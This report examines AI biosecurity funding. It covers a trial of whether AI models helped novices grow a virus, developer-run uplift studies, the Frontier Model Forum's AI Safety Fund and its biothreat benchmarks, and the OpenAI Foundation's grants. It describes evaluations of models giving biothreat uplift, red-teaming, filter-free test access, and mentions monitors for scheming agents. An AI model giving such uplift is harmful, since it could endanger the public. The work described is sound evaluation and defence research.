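Because the main result was so uninformative, the researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate makes better use of the data, since far more people succeeded at single tasks than at the whole sequence. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval still includes the possibilities that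 AI has no effect or makes success less likely. The estimate also applies to a single task, so it doesn't measure the increase in the number of people who could make a virus.

There are other signs of modest help. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. That difference is statistically significant, but the researchers didn't adjust for having made several such comparisons.

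The trial is much better evidence against the very large effect that many people had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report advance predictions of the result from 77 forecasters and specialists. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. The forecast for the AI group amounts to about 21 people, but four succeeded. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

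### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people get only by doing it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If it is right, better models might not help novices much.

But the models also gave a lot of wrong advice. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out how much this mattered. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, was a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It concentrates on the DNA task, where participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17.

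Of the 56 people in the AI group who asked for the correct fragments, many ordered several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with the right fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis counted all 56, which gave a success rate of 21% and made it look as if most had failed at the bench work. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at bench work, so the others might not have done as well with the same advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

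### Who paid, and who could stop publication

Hong and colleagues name three funders: the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is a body of AI developers, and it drew on experts from its "member firms" for its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Sentinel Bio is a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The paper has no breakdown of the $1.9 million by funder, so the developers' share is unknown.

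Hong and colleagues credit five of the authors with conceiving and designing the trial. They consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it, so nobody seems to have commissioned the trial the way OpenAI commissions a test of its own model. The developers' staff were still fairly close to the work. In their acknowledgements, Hong and colleagues thank 15 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the design or operations. The models ran without their safety filters. The developers presumably arranged this, since ordinary customers cannot switch the filters off.

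Control over publication is the most delicate issue. The Frontier Model Forum announced the trial in its *Latest from the FMF*, dated 13 June 2025, two weeks before the first session. It promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. Hong and colleagues confirm that the board authorised publication, and disclose that one of its ten members represented the Forum and another represented Sentinel Bio. They do not say whether a single member could have blocked the paper.

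The authors declare no competing interests. This need not be misleading, because such statements usually concern authors' own interests and the paper lists its grants separately. But a reader who checked only that statement would not learn that AI developers had paid for some of the work.

### Trials that developers run themselves

When a developer runs its own trial, it usually chooses the participants and tasks, supplies the model, marks the results or commissions the marking, and decides what to report in the system card. In an early example from January 2024, OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students write answers about the steps of making a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with the internet alone. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 improved the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-4 is long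 out of date, and the study is now mostly of interest as a model for later ones.

Anthropic has reported larger effects. In a trial for its Claude Opus 4.5 system card, people with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a virus and did 1.97 times as well with the model as with the internet alone. In another, for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates averaged scores of 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, although none of their plans was fully workable. Participants in these trials produced plans and written answers. Developers and governments have also tried hands-on studies, but Hong and colleagues describe the earlier ones as rare and limited to ten people at most or to short tasks.

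The developers' own trials have produced more worrying numbers than the trial they jointly helped to fund. The comparison is not fair, because experts writing a plan are in a very different position from novices growing cells. Still, it counts against the idea that developer-funded trials reliably produce reassuring results.

### Whether developers gained from the result

Developers stand to gain when a trial finds no significant effect. If models do not help novices, there is less reason to pay for stronger safeguards or to frustrate biologists with refusals. The result also changed some forecasters' estimates of risk. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or causes at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate and nine raised it. The median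 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This trial would have been hard to rig, however. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the analysts wrote their code before they knew who was in which group. The researchers made two late changes, both before they knew which group had done better. They lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure for both groups, because participants had received so little DNA, and they switched to a significance test better suited to small numbers. The low power does not look deliberate either. If the forecasters' median guesses had been right, the trial would have had about a three in four chance of detecting the difference.

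The developers also do not seem to have become less cautious because of the result. Seven months after the paper came out, The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were expanding their work on biological testing and access controls. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A more serious concern is that if the models had turned many novices into competent virus builders, a board of security experts might have had good reasons to delay the paper or cut it heavily. It would have had no such reason to hold back a finding of little effect. Over several trials, this could make the public record more reassuring than the full evidence, even if every board member acted honestly. Announcing a trial in advance helps, because people will notice if no results appear.

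Funders can also influence what the public learns by choosing which questions to study. The trial studied novices doing known procedures. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of whether AI helps experts create something new, which he thinks will be substantially harder to run. An industry funder that paid only for novice trials could leave that question unanswered without interfering in any of them. As with drug companies that pay for trials of their own products, it helps to look at which studies exist as well as how well each was done.

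### Whether anyone else would have paid

Funders other than AI developers would plausibly have paid for this trial. Two of its three funders were not developers. Coefficient Giving now invites uplift studies, and $1.9 million is less than 2% of what it expects to direct to biosecurity in 2026. Righetti considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a study, and he suggests government AI safety institutes as an alternative to pooled contributions from companies.

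It is harder to say whether anyone else would have paid for the trial in early 2025. Active Site, then called Panoplia Laboratories, had been a small nonprofit developing antiviral medicines. In an earlier appeal, it had found half of the $300,000 it was seeking for a project. The trial was a big step up, because it cost six times as much as that project and nobody had run one like it at that scale. The Forum's support probably made that step easier and may have brought the trial forward.

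Other donors cannot easily replace the developers' cooperation. A foundation could have paid the wages and rented the laboratory, but it would still have needed three companies to provide models without their biological filters. With the filters on, blocked answers would have made the result harder to interpret, much as refusals did in SecureBio's April tests.

### Models that nobody has tested this way

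The AI group began with OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. It gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks left in the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. No published laboratory trial has tested novices with any later model, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, reports results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is another benchmark, with 100 tasks in interpreting laboratory data.

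Righetti would like a new trial about every six months. Developers could keep releasing models between trials and tighten the safeguards if a trial went badly. He accepts that this would not work for a release that a developer cannot take back.

Active Site advertised a second study for 26 June to 21 August 2026, again with some people using AI and others not. The advertisement does not identify the models or the funder. In MATS's *Active Site*, a page recruiting research fellows, the nonprofit says it expects the study to produce a rich dataset, including chat logs and notebooks. Before the study, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected about 7% of the AI group to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026. Active Site has not yet published results.

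## The AI Safety Fund: grants pooled by competing developers

The Frontier Model Forum, which helped pay for the laboratory trial, also runs a grant scheme called the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it through the Forum in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Part of that came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum now lists Schmidt Sciences in place of Schmidt. The Forum reports only the fund's total, so the developers' share is unknown.

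Earlier in 2023, the companies had pledged at the White House to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum's launch announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, calls the fund an important part of meeting that pledge. The Forum wanted most of the money to go to new ways of evaluating and red-teaming models.

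### How a project gets a grant

The fund approached researchers for its first grants instead of holding an open competition, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, published in April 2024. The fund would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed. That excluded pre-release assessments like SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, so grantees could find a serious problem only after the public had the model.

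The second round was open to anyone eligible. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), its call for biosecurity proposals, came out on 18 November 2024. Applicants had a week to send questions and until 20 January 2025 to apply. University laboratories, nonprofits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could all do so. The call suggested six topics:

- whether models can help someone conceal work on a biological weapon, for instance by dealing with contract laboratories for them
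- whether models make specialised biological design software more dangerous
- how useful models are as research assistants to someone planning misuse
- whether models know how a person might get hold of a dangerous virus
- how to remove hazardous knowledge from a model so that users cannot recover it
- how to build safeguards that survive when users modify a model they have downloaded

Grants ranged from about $350,000 to $600,000 and lasted at most a year, and the fund expected to support eight to ten projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity. A parallel call, the AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), had a cap of $500,000. Reviewers scored biosecurity proposals on eight criteria, including feasibility, the team's record and plans for handling dangerous findings. The fund preferred open publication, and applicants who wanted to restrict access to their results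 had to justify it. With an applicant's permission, the fund might pass a strong proposal to other donors. The fund promised not to rule out applicants for holding critical views of its funders.

The Forum announced the results on 11 December 2025, nearly 11 months after the deadline. Eleven grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, had received over $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That averages a little over $450,000 each. Some grantees may have received their money well before the announcement. Any who did not were still waiting while the entire laboratory trial took place and developers released several generations of the models the grantees had proposed to study.

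### What the fund bought in biology

The table combines the December awards that appear to concern biology with two earlier projects that the Frontier Model Forum described in June 2025.

| Recipient | Project | Forum's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Virology Capabilities Test | June 2025 |
| Nemesys Insights | Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | June 2025 |
| SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | December 2025 |
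| California Institute of Technology | BioSentinel, an AI system to detect "protein mimetic biothreats" | December 2025 |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks | December 2025 |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | December 2025 |

The Forum gives titles for the December projects but no individual amounts. The title of FutureHouse's project does not mention biology, although much of FutureHouse's work is in that field. If the four biology grants were of average size, they made up about $1.8 million of the second round, and about three-quarters of that went to testing AI models. Only the Caltech project looks like a defence against a biological threat, and the fund has bought no respirators or wastewater sequencing.

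### How SecureBio and its partners built the virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known project the fund has supported. SecureBio built it mainly with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) also lists researchers from the MIT Media Lab and UFABC, a Brazilian university.

The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* describes a test designed to measure what virologists learn at the bench and rarely write down. Virologists with doctorates wrote and validated the questions, which were meant to be "Google-proof". Some questions include original micrographs and photographs that a model has to interpret much as a researcher would. The human comparison was also demanding, because a model could be compared with each virologist on questions from that person's own specialism. OpenAI's o3,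 the best model when the test came out in April 2025, beat 94% of the virologists.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own model, says the team kept explicitly hazardous material out of the questions. It lists 279 questions in the full test, while the Forum gave 322. SecureBio may have dropped some, which would make scores from different years harder to compare. Beam was tested on only the 107 questions that need no images.

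The Frontier Model Forum says developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the benchmark's questions. Restricting access presumably also helps keep the answers out of models' training data. OpenAI uses the benchmark for one of its capability thresholds, and xAI includes it in its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length. But xAI's numerical limit for releasing a model came from a different benchmark, which it had developed with SecureBio. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions.

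According to the Center for AI Safety, xAI added safeguards because of the virology paper. The Center helped create the paper's test, so it has some interest in showing that the test mattered, but the claim is specific enough that xAI could have disputed it. The researchers had recommended that developers go further, keeping such virology skills out of public models altogether and letting only vetted researchers use them. Developers have mostly relied on refusals and filters instead.

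### The benchmark for bacteria

The company Nemesys Insights built the second benchmark. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* that the team collected over 7,000 candidate prompts by searching the web, red-teaming and going through existing benchmarks. The team then removed duplicates, weak questions and prompts that would reveal little about uplift, which left 1,010. They tied each prompt to a step that someone planning an attack would have to take, so that a developer could see where a model's help was most worrying.

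In a pilot, the team ran the prompts through one frontier model and had people judge its answers. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* that the benchmark is a viable way to assess a model's risk quickly. Results from one model are limited evidence, especially when the people who built the benchmark also ran the pilot. The need for human judges also makes the benchmark slower to repeat than the virology test, which a computer can mark.

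### From an outside manager to the developers' own body

At first the companies gave the job of running the fund to the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on subjects from climate to public health. The Frontier Model Forum called Meridian the fund's independent administrator, and the biosecurity call described the fund as independent of its funders.

Even then, the separation was incomplete, because the planned advisory committee included experts from AI companies alongside independent experts and experienced grantmakers. Meridian also planned to draw on the technical and operational expertise of the Forum's member companies (Meridian Institute, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund*, 2023). This gave the firms under study a voice in the fund, though it is understandable, since few people outside those companies knew how to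 test frontier models in 2023.

On 12 May 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would wind down by the end of September and lay off most of its staff. The Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a financial crisis, a decline in upcoming work and the funding environment for American nonprofits. Nothing in its account suggests that its work for AI developers caused the closure.

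The Frontier Model Forum then took over the fund. A transition notice from the AI Safety Fund, preserved in a copy of its old website, presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. An earlier version of the Forum's page about the fund stressed that Meridian's administration was independent. The current version, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, says that the Forum has managed the fund directly since Meridian's announcement, but still describes the research as independent. Grantees may well do their work independently, but an association of the companies they study now controls the money.

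It is unclear who picked the 11 grantees. Applicants sent proposals to a fund that Meridian ran, and the Forum announced the winners. The Forum credits a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or say whether Meridian finished choosing the grantees before it closed. The Forum also doesn't say in its announcement whether the old conflict-of-interest policy and the promise to critics still apply.

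The Forum was a convenient successor because it already knew the fund, and a search for another manager could have further delayed grants that were already late. But developers can put money into a pool without running it. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a fund, the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It had over £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first awards went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

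Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence how the institute selects projects. OpenAI's assurance is more believable because a public body runs the selection, but the institute also tests OpenAI's models, so it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the company. The Alignment Project does not cover biology, but the AI Safety Fund could have used a similar structure.

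### Which pressures pooling removes

Suppose a grantee shows that Google's model gives far more dangerous answers than its rivals' models do. If Google stopped contributing, the other companies could keep the fund going, and they may even welcome the finding. A grantee with a single corporate funder doesn't have this protection.

Pooling also makes it harder for one company to take control of the product. The Center for AI Safety notes that OpenAI owned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and that people who had contributed to the dataset had not known this. One of the four competitors could have owned the virology test only if the other three had agreed. Even xAI, which was not among the fund's founding companies, could use the test.

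This protection weakens when a grantee also works for individual companies, because a company that dislikes a finding can give its next contract to someone else without touching the pooled grant. SecureBio tests models for OpenAI and licenses its benchmarks to developers. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) shows that Nemesys assessed an Amazon model.

Pooling does not counter interests that all the companies share, because competition gives none of them a reason to fund research that would cost them all money. They would all rather avoid expensive delays before a release, liability for harm and rules that force them to admit outside testers. The fund's biosecurity call covered technical research and had no topic on whether voluntary testing is enough. A fund can reasonably specialise, and other donors can pay for policy work.

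The Center's newsletter also points to an argument by Stephen Casper and Laura Hiscott, who compare corporate influence over AI research with the tobacco industry's and say that it obstructs sensible policy. The fund's record only partly fits that comparison, because the companies have paid for work that revealed unwelcome facts about their models. The fund's virology test produced unfavorable headlines for developers, and its December grantees include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. It is harder to judge what the companies declined to fund, because the Forum has not published the roughly 90 unsuccessful proposals.

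### How much is left

The fund's grants are large enough to pay for a benchmark like the virology test, which Righetti estimates at $0.4 million. But the novice trial cost $1.9 million, more than three times the fund's largest biosecurity grant, and a trial every six months would cost $3.8 million a year. The one-year limit on grants also makes it hard for a nonprofit to use them to hire permanent staff.

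Applicants sought far more money than was available, some $45 million if the 100 or so proposals were about as large as the average award. Many of the rejected projects may have been weak, and some will have found money elsewhere. SecureBio's ABC-Bench, which developers also use, had other backers. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "collaborator organizations" in *ABC-Bench*. Coefficient Giving expects to direct about ten times the AI Safety Fund's launch total to biosecurity in 2026 alone, while the fund has also had to cover cybersecurity and AI agents.

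The fund probably has less than $5 million left, after spending more than $5 million on its second round and an unknown sum on its first. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. It does not say whether these bottlenecks include biology, and it mentions no new contributions on its page. Without any, another round as large as the last would probably empty the fund.

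## The OpenAI Foundation: what it has pledged and what it has granted

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has pledged about $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", its name for helping society withstand the harm AI could do. By comparison, the AI Safety Fund started with a little over $10 million. AI resilience includes protection against engineered pandemics. The Foundation has awarded grants to hundreds of organisations, but only SecureBio is publicly known to have received one for work on biological threats.

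### A charity that owns about a quarter of a company

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later built a business inside it. In October 2025 it turned that business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a public mission written into its legal purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. After the change it held shares that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, which was about 26% of the company, according to Neowin. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI called the extra amount "significant" but gave no figure.

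The Foundation appoints the company's directors and mostly chooses members of its own board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. When the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince became directors in mid-2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that they were joining OpenAI's boards. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who also advises CAISI, is a partial exception. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation gives him a vote only on its own board, and he attends the company's as an observer.

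### What a fall in OpenAI's value would do

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time of the deal. The table shows what would happen to the Foundation if that value halved.

| | October 2025 valuation | Half that valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $500 billion | $250 billion |
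| Foundation's 26% | $130 billion | $65 billion |
| Part of the stake it must sell to raise $1 billion | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Part of the stake it must sell to raise $25 billion | 19% | 38% |

If OpenAI's share price halved, the Foundation's $130 billion stake would lose $65 billion, more than two and a half times its whole pledge, before the Foundation had made a single grant. The remaining stake would still cover the pledge on paper, but the Foundation would have to give up nearly two-fifths of its shares to pay it. OpenAI's valuation changes with every funding round, so $130 billion is only a starting point. At any valuation, a fall in the share price reduces the stake's value by the same percentage.

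Laboratories can't pay wages in OpenAI shares, so unless someone gives the Foundation cash, it has to sell some of its shares or borrow against them before it can fund anything. Because OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, the Foundation would have to find a private buyer or wait for a sale that the company arranges, and a very large sale could push the price down. Borrowing would let the Foundation keep its shares, but a fall in their price would then cut its net worth by a larger percentage. If it borrowed $10 billion and spent it on grants, a halving of the share price would take its net worth from $120 billion to $55 billion, a drop of 54%. The lender might then also ask for more shares as security.

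The Foundation could presumably sell ordinary shares and still choose the company's directors, because OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) ties control to a special class of shares, Class N.

In the week of the deal, an OpenAI Forum write-up described the nonprofit as able to start using its resources "immediately". But the charity had very little cash of its own. Its total assets in 2024 were $14.7 million, according to figures Grantable takes from its tax filing. The Foundation has since announced grants worth many times that, and those announcements don't explain how it raises the money.

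If an OpenAI model helped someone start a serious outbreak, the company's value would probably fall sharply, and the Foundation's endowment with it, just when the Foundation most needed money for the response. Grants already paid would be safe, so it matters how quickly the Foundation pays out what it has pledged.

### From a pledge to a payment

Taylor announced the Foundation's $25 billion pledge in October 2025 without saying over what period it would spend the money, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The report described the part of the pledge outside health as protection against AI's cybersecurity risks. Biosecurity became an explicit focus five months later.

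That came in March 2026, along with an annual target. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. At that rate the $25 billion would last 25 years, though the Foundation presumably means to speed up. The target is also broader than the pledge, because it includes spending on jobs and community groups. "Invest" can cover more than grants. The initial $250 million that Siddarth and Zaremba committed to the jobs programme in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* includes the Foundation's own direct work.

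An announced grant is a firmer commitment than a target, since a named recipient can complain if the money never arrives. But the Foundation sometimes announces grants before finalising them. In April 2026, Trefethen wrote in *AI for Alzheimer's* that the Foundation was "working to finalise" more than $100 million for six research institutions. Within days, Local News Matters (2026) reported this as a $100 million grant.

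Tax filings are the best public record of what the Foundation has paid, and the latest one that Grantable lists covers 2024. The Foundation gave $7.6 million in 22 grants that year. Almeida (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants*, compares this with the new $1 billion target, which is about 130 times as large. The charity had done little for years before 2024. Granted AI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* reports that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019.

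Those years are weak evidence about what the Foundation will pay now, because it did not yet have its $130 billion stake. But they mean its staff are building a very large grantmaking operation almost from nothing. A filing covering 2026 will probably not appear before 2027.

### Grants announced by early October 2026

The last column of the table gives the stage each sum had reached when the Foundation or the recipient announced it.

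| Date | Purpose | Amount | Recipients | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Community groups | $40.5 million | 208 US nonprofits | Awarded |
| Spring 2026 | Community groups, rest of the first fund | $9.5 million | Organisations using AI in their work | Awarded |
| April 2026 | Alzheimer's research | Over $100 million | Six research institutions | Being finalised |
| May 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250 million | None named | Committed |
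| Early June 2026 | AI resilience | Over $130 million | None named | Being finalised |
| Summer 2026 | Outbreak detection | $17.2 million | SecureBio | Granted; probably part of the resilience total |
| 13 August 2026 | Hepatitis C treatment, later HIV prevention and some cancers | $100 million | Common Health Coalition | Committed |
| 15 September 2026 | Health datasets | Over $125 million | Nonprofits and universities | Not stated |
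| 1 October 2026 | Community groups, second fund | $50 million | 163 US nonprofits | Awarded |

If SecureBio's grant is part of the resilience total, the table adds up to about $805 million, of which about $765 million was announced after Taylor set the target. In August 2026, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that it was "well on our way" to $1 billion. That was fair judging by announcements alone, but the jobs and resilience programmes make up half of the $765 million, and SecureBio is the only recipient publicly linked to either. The total excludes any money for the Foundation's newer announcements on crop forecasting for small farmers, voice technology and cities, so the Foundation may be closer to the target than the table shows.

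Some of the committed money will also take years to reach recipients. In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Makanju announced the $100 million for the Common Health Coalition, a group of American health organisations. The coalition's first goal is to at least double hepatitis C cure rates in eight states and localities within two years, according to the American Hospital Association. It may therefore still be receiving instalments well after March 2027, when Taylor's one-year period for the $1 billion ends.

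The community grants are the best documented. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes the first $40.5 million as unrestricted. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that more than 3,000 nonprofits applied for it, outside advisers reviewed the applications, and the Foundation's board made the final decisions. For the second fund, the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 recipients, who may use any company's AI products or none. The average grant was about $195,000 in the first round and $307,000 in the second fund. By contrast, when the Foundation set out its resilience programme, it mentioned no open call or outside reviewers.

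### How much of this is for biological security

Biosecurity is one of four subjects within the resilience programme, and the two largest health programmes concern Alzheimer's disease and research data. News coverage could easily make the biological share of the $1 billion seem larger than it is. Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm* reported that the money would address "novel biological threats" and the economic disruption caused by automation.

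The other three are cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives a total of more than $130 million for all four but does not break it down. Biosecurity's part is therefore between SecureBio's $17.2 million and about $130 million. An equal split would give it $32.5 million, though the Foundation has given no sign that it splits the money equally. The $17.2 million is 1.7% of the $1 billion target, and the full $130 million would be 13%. The programme may have grown since June.

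A complete list of the Foundation's publicly named biological grantees has one entry:

- SecureBio, $17.2 million, for its outbreak-detection team.

SecureBio announced this grant itself. In June, Zaremba promised that the Foundation would publish its resilience grants "soon", but four months later the Foundation's list of recent news had no post about a biological grant. In late September, the Foundation still linked to Zaremba's June essay as the latest news on resilience. Other biological grantees may be waiting for a contract or an announcement date.

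The list excludes several other gifts that might seem to qualify. Scientific American reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, got its grant from the company rather than the Foundation. The Foundation's 2024 gift to the Meridian Institute may have paid for some biology, but only through another grantmaker. The hepatitis C project addresses an infectious disease, but it aims to get more patients a highly effective cure that doctors have had for more than a decade.

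It is harder to decide whether the health datasets count as biosecurity. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives three examples. OpenADMET will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, CTD Commons will publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, and the University of North Carolina will produce data for personalised cancer vaccines. OpenADMET's data could help someone develop an antiviral as easily as a heart drug. But if that made the datasets biosecurity, nearly all basic medical research would count too, and the figure would no longer show how much money was available for pandemic defence.

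### Prevention, detection and defence

In his bio-resilience strategy, Zaremba favours "pathogen-agnostic" measures, which work whatever the pathogen is, because he thinks people could misuse advanced AI to create a wide range of biological threats. For example, a stockpile of smallpox vaccine would do nothing against an engineered influenza virus, but a good respirator would filter out both viruses.

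The strategy has three parts. Prevention means making it harder for attackers to get expertise, equipment and materials. Detection means spotting and tracking new outbreaks early, which is the purpose of SecureBio's sequencing project. Defence covers protective equipment, systems that clean indoor air, and medical countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines. Medical countermeasures fit the strategy least well because most vaccines work against only one pathogen or a few close relatives, though a drug that worked against many viruses would fit.

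Two items on this list, detection and air cleaning, overlap with work that Coefficient Giving now gives lower priority, so the Foundation is an obvious second place for groups in those fields to apply. So far, the Foundation is known to have funded only the detection work. Zaremba sets no budget or measurable goal for any of the three parts and says the Foundation will share more about its strategy later.

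The Foundation can also reduce biological risk without making grants. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the nonprofit can veto the release of a new model under OpenAI's agreements with state officials. The Foundation could therefore block a model that gave attackers too much expertise, while other biosecurity donors can only fund defences against models that others choose to release.

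OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that no company can deal with such threats alone and that society as a whole must respond. He has a point, because a veto at OpenAI has no effect on a rival's model, while a respirator protects its wearer whichever company's model the attacker used. The argument also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models, because it moves part of the burden of safety from the developer to everyone else. Money for respirators is still worth accepting, but there is reason to check whether the Foundation is as willing to use its veto as it is to make grants.

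### Who moved to the Foundation

Taylor named five senior staff in March 2026, three of whom had worked at OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, became head of AI resilience and so runs the biosecurity programme. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global impact, took charge of work with charities and civil society. Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early member of OpenAI and had held senior roles at Oracle and Dropbox. Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, had worked at Deloitte and Twitter.

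The fifth, Jacob Trefethen, came from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants, so he has experience giving away money on this scale. At the Foundation he heads life sciences and is responsible for the Alzheimer's and dataset grants. His move therefore doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving's biosecurity staff now direct the Foundation's biological grants, although Zaremba thanks Trefethen, among others, for help with his essay on resilience.

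Taylor does not say whether the staff who came from OpenAI kept their shares in the company. If they did, they have a personal stake in OpenAI's value in addition to the Foundation's stake.

The Foundation's team was still small in August 2026, and it was hiring for more than 20 posts, including a head of grant operations and a chief of staff for the resilience programme. Until it fills them, the Foundation will probably prefer a few large grants, because a $20 million proposal takes less than ten times as much work to check as a $2 million one. That would favour established nonprofits such as SecureBio over small or new ones.

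### Critics of its independence, and the states' conditions

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, compared the new arrangement to a corporate foundation that will serve the interests of the business. He said the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days and most of the directors who had removed him left, so the episode mostly supports Weissman.

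The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up too much for its 26% stake. He says it had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion, and that it surrendered much of that along with valuable powers of control. If he is right, the nonprofit should be far richer than it is. However, the smaller stake does not limit its biosecurity grants, since the $1 billion target is less than 1% of what it kept.

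The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, examined the deal for about a year before letting it go ahead. According to Delaware News (2025), the state government's news site, Delaware's attorney general wanted the company's safety mission to take priority over its financial interests and wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. As a condition of not objecting, she obtained a commitment that the nonprofit would keep control of the company, including the sole power to appoint its directors. California's agreement contains a similar promise, which lasts as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N shares.

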